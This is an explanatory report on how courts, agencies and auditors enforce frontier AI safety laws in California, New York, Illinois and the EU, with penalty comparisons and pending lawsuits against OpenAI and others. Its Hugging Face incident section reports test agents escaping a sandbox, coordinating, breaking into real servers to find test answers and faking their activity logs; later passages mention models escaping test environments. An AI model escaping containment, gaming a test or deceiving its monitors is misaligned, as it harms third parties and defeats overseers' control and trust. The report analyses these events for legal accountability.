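# Courts and Auditors as Enforcers of Binding AI Safety Requirements

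## What does enforcing an AI safety requirement involve, and who can do it?

An AI safety requirement is a duty on a company that builds AI systems to find, limit or disclose the dangers those systems pose. For years, most of these duties were promises that companies announced and could later revise or drop. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written some of them into law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These legal duties are binding requirements, which means a developer that breaks one faces a legal consequence it cannot waive.

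Enforcing an AI safety requirement means applying its text to what a company does, which takes six steps. Someone writes the rule, and someone interprets it. Someone monitors the company, and someone, perhaps a different body, concludes that the company has broken the rule. Then someone imposes a consequence, such as a fine from a judge, and someone hears the appeal.

Three kinds of institution can enforce an AI safety requirement: agencies, courts and auditors. An agency, such as the European Commission's AI Office, is a part of government with a specialised task. A court decides disputes that parties bring to it. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's systems and practices against a standard and reports what it finds.

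| Step | Agency | Court | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Issues regulations where a statute allows it | Builds up duties case by case, as in the law of negligence | Drafts technical standards that a statute or contract may adopt |
| Interpreting it | Publishes guidance | Gives a reading that binds the parties and often later cases | Decides what counts as passing |
| Monitoring | Collects reports, inspects | Sees mainly what the parties bring | Examines systems and records, sometimes from inside the company |
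| Finding a breach | Investigates and decides | Rules on the evidence | Reports a failure to meet the standard |
| Imposing a consequence | Fines or blocks, where a statute allows it | Orders, penalties, damages | Withholds a certificate |
| Hearing an appeal | Reviews its own decision | Reviews agencies and lower courts | Runs a complaints procedure, if it has one |

An auditor depends on a statute, a contract or the developer's consent, both for access and for its findings to have any effect.

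Real regimes divide the steps in different ways. In the European Union, legislators wrote the AI Act. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission publishes guidelines on what the Act means, receives incident reports and alone enforces the part on frontier models, while the EU courts can overrule the Commission's interpretation.

California leaves part of the first step to developers. SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Analysts for the California Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers can therefore influence the second step too, by explaining what their own rules mean when they release a model, and this gives them a good part of the control over enforcement.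 In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

Courts can settle a case on the meaning of one word. In 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from parts of its supply chain after the company refused to permit the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The case concerned a procurement law, but a court could decide a case under a safety law in the same way. The procurement law covers the risk that a person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three appeal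 judges took "manipulate" in the dictionary sense of skilful handling, which needs no bad intent, and upheld the exclusion. The third dissented, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. LawAI objects that, on the majority's reading, nearly any deliberate design choice could count as manipulation.

### Specific rules and broad standards

The more precisely drafters write a requirement, the less they leave for others to interpret. Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and an open one a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example of each, though it uses "principle" for "standard". Its principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and its rule is that developers must evaluate such systems for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol.

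A developer can check in advance whether it has followed a protocol, and an enforcer can check afterwards at modest cost. But protocols go out of date, and a company can follow every step of one without examining a danger that nobody listed. A requirement to be "safe and secure" covers unlisted dangers, but a developer may not know what it must do to comply until someone with authority has decided.

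Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and move towards rules as knowledge grows. The assumptions they state for this approach include that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

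A broad principle also shifts power to its enforcers, because it leaves them much more to decide than a detailed rule does. The case for principles therefore depends on the quality of the body that will apply them.

### Control before harm, liability after it

Enforcement can begin before or after someone is harmed. Under a licensing system it begins before, because a company may not release its product until an authority agrees. The US federal government now runs something close to this for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system, and in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework behind it.

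Liability is a duty to pay for harm caused to others, and a court decides after the harm occurs whether someone is liable. For example, British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The argument for liability is largely that the developer knows its own systems best, so it should choose its precautions and pay damages if it chose badly, and that a court can examine an actual event. The argument for control is that some harms are too large for any company to pay for, and no payment can undo a death. A firm that would go bankrupt at one billion dollars of damages has no further financial reason to avoid causing a hundred billion. The drawback of control is that the authority must decide with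 less evidence, before any harm has occurred, and will sometimes stop a harmless model.

Much AI safety law can be enforced even when nobody has been hurt. For example, a developer that fails to publish its safety framework can owe a penalty.

### The instruments and who can use them today

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A party that disobeys is in contempt of court and faces punishment. Only a judge can issue one, and only when someone entitled to sue asks for it.

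A *civil penalty* is money owed to the state for breaking a law, whether or not anyone was harmed. The California attorney general enforces SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In a suit against OpenAI, the attorney general is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the state's older unfair-competition law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The European Commission can fine a frontier developer without going to court first, though the developer can challenge the fine in court.

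*Damages* are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the injured party, who must normally prove both the harm and its cause.

A *certificate* is an auditor's statement that a developer has met a standard. Any auditor can give a client one today, but it has legal force only if a statute or contract provides for it. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Pressure to hire one is growing, however. The White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

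A *gate* is a point in development or release that a developer may not pass until a named body has approved. In the United States, the federal executive comes closest to controlling a gate, and it has shown that it can also stop a model already on sale. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that effectively forced the company to switch off two new models three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The directive barred access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

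Current proposals would write this power into law and keep it with government. According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills before Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that agencies or licensed independent organisations should test models. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes his scheme, the regulator would still be the one to ban a release.

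### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. By 8 July some had got onto the internet and were leaving one another messages on an improvised board. From 11 July they broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to figures from the research organisation METR in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports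 that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it disclosed its part on 21 July.

Which duty might OpenAI have broken? The most obvious candidate is the duty to report. Under SB 53 a frontier developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the clock started on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took the definition apart and found that three of its four categories require actual harm of kinds that did not occur here. The remaining category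 has three conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. METR later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the deception condition now looks easier to meet. The second condition is also arguable, since the test was meant to elicit hacking on a set task and not an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because no one was injured and the financial loss was limited. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the main model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing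 operations, and LawAI observes that public data do not confirm whether the model exceeded that threshold. The duty therefore remains uncertain, both because of the missing data and because no decision has settled what the vague phrase means.

So far, an official has decided whether the hack met the threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. That is one agency's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

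In Europe, OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, though it is less clear that it was required to. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI stresses that those guidelines do not bind the courts.

OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026); Mission Local gives the window as 26 June to 13 July. Both windows exclude May, when OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated. An enforcer would most want to know about these matters, but an auditor who needs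 the company's consent cannot insist on examining them.

Older, more general laws may cover conduct that SB 53 does not. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right shared by the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

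The suit came nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and a judgment is further off. The Commerce Department, by contrast, stopped Anthropic's models three days after their launch, and Anthropic had them back online by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, whereas a court would ordinarily have to give reasons that the losing side could appeal.

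The incident leaves three questions open. Should courts or auditors hold binding power over frontier developers, or should they divide the steps of enforcement with agencies? How does that power affect whoever holds it, whether a court that has to supervise engineering or an auditor whose report can stop its own client's product? And who decides what the rule means when a developer, an official and a judge can each read the same words differently?

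## What powers do courts and auditors have under the AI safety laws now in force?

The American state laws on frontier AI share most of their text. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois adopted "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's framework and audit duties begin in 2028. In the European Union, the Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers on 2 August 2026.

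### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models used only inside the company.

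The framework is binding because the developer must "comply with" it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test and then skips it, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

A developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that no longer wants to run a test it promised can apparently amend its framework, skip the test and explain why up to a month later. A judge might then have to decide whether an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen was already in effect when the company skipped the test.

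California gave no agency a general power to interpret the framework duties. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules as substitutes for the state's own, and the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature. The courts must therefore interpret the duties, and the legislature told them to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Because the legislature's stated purpose was greater transparency, this instruction helps the attorney general more in a dispute over disclosure than in one over whether a safeguard was strong enough.

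Good faith is a defence to only some violations. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. If the attorney general had sued over the OpenAI release that the Midas Project complained of, OpenAI could have argued that it had read the framework correctly. But an honest misreading would still have been a breach, and honesty could at most have reduced the penalty.

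The state's monitoring depends on what developers send in. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of developers' own assessments of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 gives the office no power to enter a company or test a model, so the state will probably learn of an undisclosed breach only if an employee reports it.

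Employees who report a violation or a serious danger can sue if the developer punishes them for it. This protection covers staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant an injunction early in the case if the employee shows "reasonable cause", and an appeal does not suspend it.

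SB 53 mentions no other injunctions. A judge who finds that a developer violated its framework can impose a penalty under the act, but an order to stop using the model would need a basis in another law. Other laws remain available because the act's duties are "cumulative" with the duties they impose.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. A company with revenue below $500 million that fails to report an incident therefore violates the law but faces no penalty under it. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement.

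California enacted two more laws regulating auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare a system, by 1 January 2028, for designating qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO to build or release a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses, among other reasons.

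If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can offer a good audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it missed the danger.

The July version of SB 813 that California Assembly analysts examined would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the advanced safety standard. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but a developer is not liable solely for ignoring them.

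The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before they sell or conduct a covered audit. Registered auditors may not have financial or employment ties that would impair their independence. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for violations and refer the case to the attorney general. The law specifies no consequence for an adverse audit finding about a developer.

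### New York

New York came closer to having judges decide whether AI developers' safeguards were adequate. An early draft of the RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement. The bill they first passed instead required developers to review their own safety protocols every year, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also required safeguards "to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court enforcing that clause would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

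The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither the audit clause nor the safeguards clause. Like California's law, it requires developers to write a framework and follow it. The final negotiations also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

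New York gained a stronger agency in return. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive the reports originally meant for the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider further reporting duties. It could therefore define a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" in advance. In California, only a court or the legislature can give such a phrase a binding interpretation.

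New York splits oversight from prosecution. Developers must report critical incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to report an incident. The New York State Senate text requires the office to "consider" passing incident reports to the attorney general, so if the office thinks an incident is minor, the only official who could take it to court may never see the report.

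The office can impose one penalty itself. No large developer may build, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and after a hearing the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement lists owners, addresses and contact people, and the office does not judge the model's safety before accepting it.

### Illinois

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, an obligation with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must retain an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

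The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. If it does not, the auditor can check the developer's test records but cannot run its own tests.

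The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

Auditors therefore help interpret the framework. To judge whether the company departed from it, and whether a departure was "material", an auditor must first decide what the framework requires. The auditor will usually do this before any official does, but its interpretation does not bind the attorney general or a judge.

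The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor need not decide whether the developer should have reported a particular event. The auditor would examine an event like the Hugging Face attack indirectly, by checking whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework. The act also doesn't require the auditor to judge the quality of the framework, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak one should pass.

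Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify its redactions and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

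To protect auditors' independence, the Illinois General Assembly barred an auditor and the developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other. The developer still chooses its auditor and may pay it, but may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

Finding an auditor may be hard. The Illinois act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" and experience with experts in frontier model safety, and Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that it describes a profession that does not exist. California's IVO criteria and registry might help, but the criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry is due a year later.

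Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act creates no private right to sue. Failing to have the audit is a violation, but receiving an adverse audit result is not. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if the federal regime includes equivalent independent audits.

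### The European Union

The European Commission can do by itself what an American attorney general must ask a judge to do. It also enforces duties set by the AI Act rather than by the developer. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that fully follows its own framework can still break the Act if its safeguards are inadequate.

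The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts to do this, with access to the model through an API or to its source code. A developer that refuses them access risks a fine. The experts' work resembles an audit, but the Commission chooses them and sets their questions. By contrast, METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits on their review of the Hugging Face attack.

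The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 calls this a "request", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach.

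If a developer challenges the fine, the EU courts may cancel, reduce or increase it. The decision already binds the developer, and the challenge does not by itself suspend it. In the American states, by contrast, the attorney general must sue and win before the developer owes anything.

The AI Act gives some private auditors binding power over certain "high-risk" AI systems. These auditors, called *notified bodies*, are organisations that national authorities have designated to assess systems before sale, such as some biometric identification systems and AI components of medical devices. Where the Act requires a notified body, a company cannot lawfully sell the system without its certificate, which the body can later suspend or withdraw. Most other high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, need only the provider's own assessment. General-purpose models do not go through notified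 bodies.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor hired under it has only the access its contract gives, and no court can penalise a company for breaking the accord alone.

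A company that expects to need federal clearance for its next model has reason to meet the SI Force's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, regardless of what a court could do.

State law may also give the accord some indirect effect. A developer that falsely claims an outside auditor has examined its management of catastrophic risk could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The penalty would be for the false statement, so a company that openly left the accord would owe nothing.

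### The regimes side by side

| Step | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, frontier models | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Developer, on subjects the statute lists | Developer; a state office can add regulations | Developer, on subjects the statute lists | EU legislators, with a voluntary code for detail | Signatories agree on broad commitments |
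| Interpreting it | Courts | State office, then courts | Auditor at first, then courts | Commission, then EU courts | Developer and its auditor |
| Monitoring | Emergency Services office receives reports | Financial-services office receives reports | Annual auditor; the state agency and attorney general receive reports | Commission can demand documents and test models | External auditor, by contract |
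| Finding a breach | Judge, if the attorney general sues | Judge, if the attorney general sues | Judge, if the attorney general sues | Commission | No body with legal authority |
| Imposing a consequence | Judge: up to $1 million per violation | Judge: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Judge: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; can seek withdrawal | None in law |
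| Hearing an appeal | Higher state courts | Higher state courts | Higher state courts | EU courts | None |

The table omits the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement, which state agencies in New York and Illinois can impose after a hearing.

### What the penalties cost a leading developer

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That is about $7.4 million an hour. The table compares the maximum penalties with revenue at that rate.

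| Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (later violation, New York and Illinois) | 24 minutes |
| $30 million (later violation, New York's original bill) | 4 hours |
| 3% of a year's turnover (EU) | 11 days |

At that revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, or 650 times the $3 million penalty. The gap is smaller in practice because the EU cap is based on the previous year's turnover and these companies are growing fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). A 3% fine on that would be $600 million, still 200 times the state maximum.

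A company that considers only money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose that completing a promised safety test would delay a launch by a week and cost the company an illustrative 1% of that week's revenue. If annual revenue is $65 billion, the delay would cost about $12.5 million, so a $3 million penalty would not make the test worthwhile even if the company were certain to pay it. If the fine were $1.95 billion, a 0.7% chance of paying it would be enough to make the test worthwhile.

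For a smaller developer, just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $3 million penalty is more than two days' revenue. The two European caps, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million.

How courts count violations could matter more than the cap on each one. None of the three state laws specifies whether a developer that ignores its framework for a year has committed one violation or 365. A daily count would bring the maximum in New York or Illinois to nearly $1.1 billion. A developer there would have a good argument that legislators presumably did not mean the penalty for breaking a framework to run daily, because they left "each day" out of it but included those words in the penalty for missing disclosure statements. SB 53 has no daily penalty, so the question is more open in California.

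A lawsuit can hurt a company in ways beyond fines. An attorney general can use it to obtain internal documents, and a finding of breach may help people who sue over actual harm. The company may also fear losing customers who bought its product partly for its safety record. These effects could well outweigh a $3 million fine, but they depend on someone discovering the breach and choosing to sue. Malackowski and Malackowski note that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois act. The companies' support is equally consistent with a belief in outside verification and a judgment that the act would place little burden on them.

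### What an auditor or a court can do without the state

None of these laws lets an auditor order a frontier developer to change or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Illinois law comes closest. If an auditor there found in 2028 that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, the auditor would report a material deviation and recommend running the test. The developer would have to publish the finding, with redactions, but could reject the recommendation and keep selling the model. If the attorney general sued, the report would be evidence, and a judge would decide whether the developer had broken its framework.

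The Illinois auditor has some leverage because the report needs a lead auditor's signature. An auditor that cannot get the records it needs can refuse to sign, and a developer without a signed report has arguably not had the audit that the act requires. The developer then risks a penalty of up to $1 million unless it finds another auditor in time. In Europe, a frontier developer that also sells a high-risk product may need a notified body's certificate for that product. Without a required certificate, the developer cannot sell the product there, but the notified body has no say over the underlying model.

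Courts can hear AI safety cases beyond those brought under the penalty clauses. Under the three state acts, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. But people who suffer harm can still sue under ordinary liability law, and SB 813 makes audits relevant evidence in such cases. In Europe, a member state can challenge a Commission decision, and a national court hearing a private dispute can ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the AI Act.

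California's protection for employees could lead a judge to interpret a safety duty even against the attorney general's wishes. Jonathan Snow's view that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold will stand in practice unless the attorney general brings a case over the missing report. But if an OpenAI safety employee had been fired for complaining internally about the failure to report and then sued, a judge would have to decide whether the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" that the company had violated SB 53. That would require the judge to consider what the reporting duty could reasonably mean. The judge could rule for the employee without deciding that OpenAI had broken the law.

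## What are courts being asked to order AI developers to do?

State laws on frontier AI give judges almost no power to halt a developer's work, so plaintiffs who want a halt have turned to older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. Between June and November 2026, ten state attorneys general and four nonprofit groups asked courts for orders that would change or stop the development of AI models. By mid-November, no judge had ruled on whether their allegations were true.

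### Florida

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County circuit court on 1 June. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and Uthmeier is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At first the case mainly concerned ChatGPT's users. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot to children while concealing its risks.

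On 28 September he extended the case to the building of models by asking for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI until trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI would have to stop:

- developing new AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent;
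- marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate (it would also have to warn users of the risks at every login);
- letting ChatGPT present itself as having feelings or thoughts, or use first-person language;
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Uthmeier relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own people. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes Uthmeier's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

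Such statements are good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. They are weaker evidence that it would accept this order, since a company can want rules for its whole industry without agreeing to an injunction against itself alone. They also hurt one part of Uthmeier's case, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk it has warned the public about.

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

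### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

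The states suing OpenAI are asking for different orders. Arkansas wants the company to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This could backfire, because developers also use testing to learn that a model is dangerous. Nebraska wants a ban on "unreasonably dangerous activities" that could harm the economy or compromise computer systems, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

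OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its reply did not address the requests about self-improving models.

The eight judges could rule differently. OpenAI could give ChatGPT different settings in Iowa and Idaho, but it cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest order on model development would tend to apply everywhere.

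### California

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company made misleading statements about safety, let agents enter other organisations' systems, and ran tests whose potential harm outweighed their social value. The suit draws on a count from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. The count covers incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks.

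Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

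Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from unlawful ones. He is asking for less than Florida is, since OpenAI could keep building models if it built and tested them differently. A judge would decide the unfair-competition claim without a jury, under the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020).

### The nonprofits

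Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They argue that California's unfair-competition law allows a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models. According to Hindustan Times, the nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' leaders and incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

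OpenAI complained that the state suits singled it out, but it could not say the same of this suit, which names five companies. Suing all five makes the case harder to prove, however, because the plaintiffs need proof against each defendant. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about OpenAI's practices but only weak evidence about Meta's.

### How a plaintiff wins an order before trial

A full trial can take years, so a plaintiff who fears an imminent danger will ask for an order sooner. A private plaintiff's filing against OpenAI, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), follows the usual sequence. It seeks a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts only until a hearing, and then a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial. Florida calls a preliminary injunction a temporary injunction. Only a plaintiff who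 wins the case can get a permanent injunction.

In California, a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction weighs two things:

1. How likely is the plaintiff to win at trial?
2. Would the plaintiff suffer more without the order than the defendant would suffer under it?

California courts deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how the harm to the plaintiff without the injunction compares with the harm to the defendant under it. The California Supreme Court held in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but that a plaintiff with no chance of winning cannot get an injunction.

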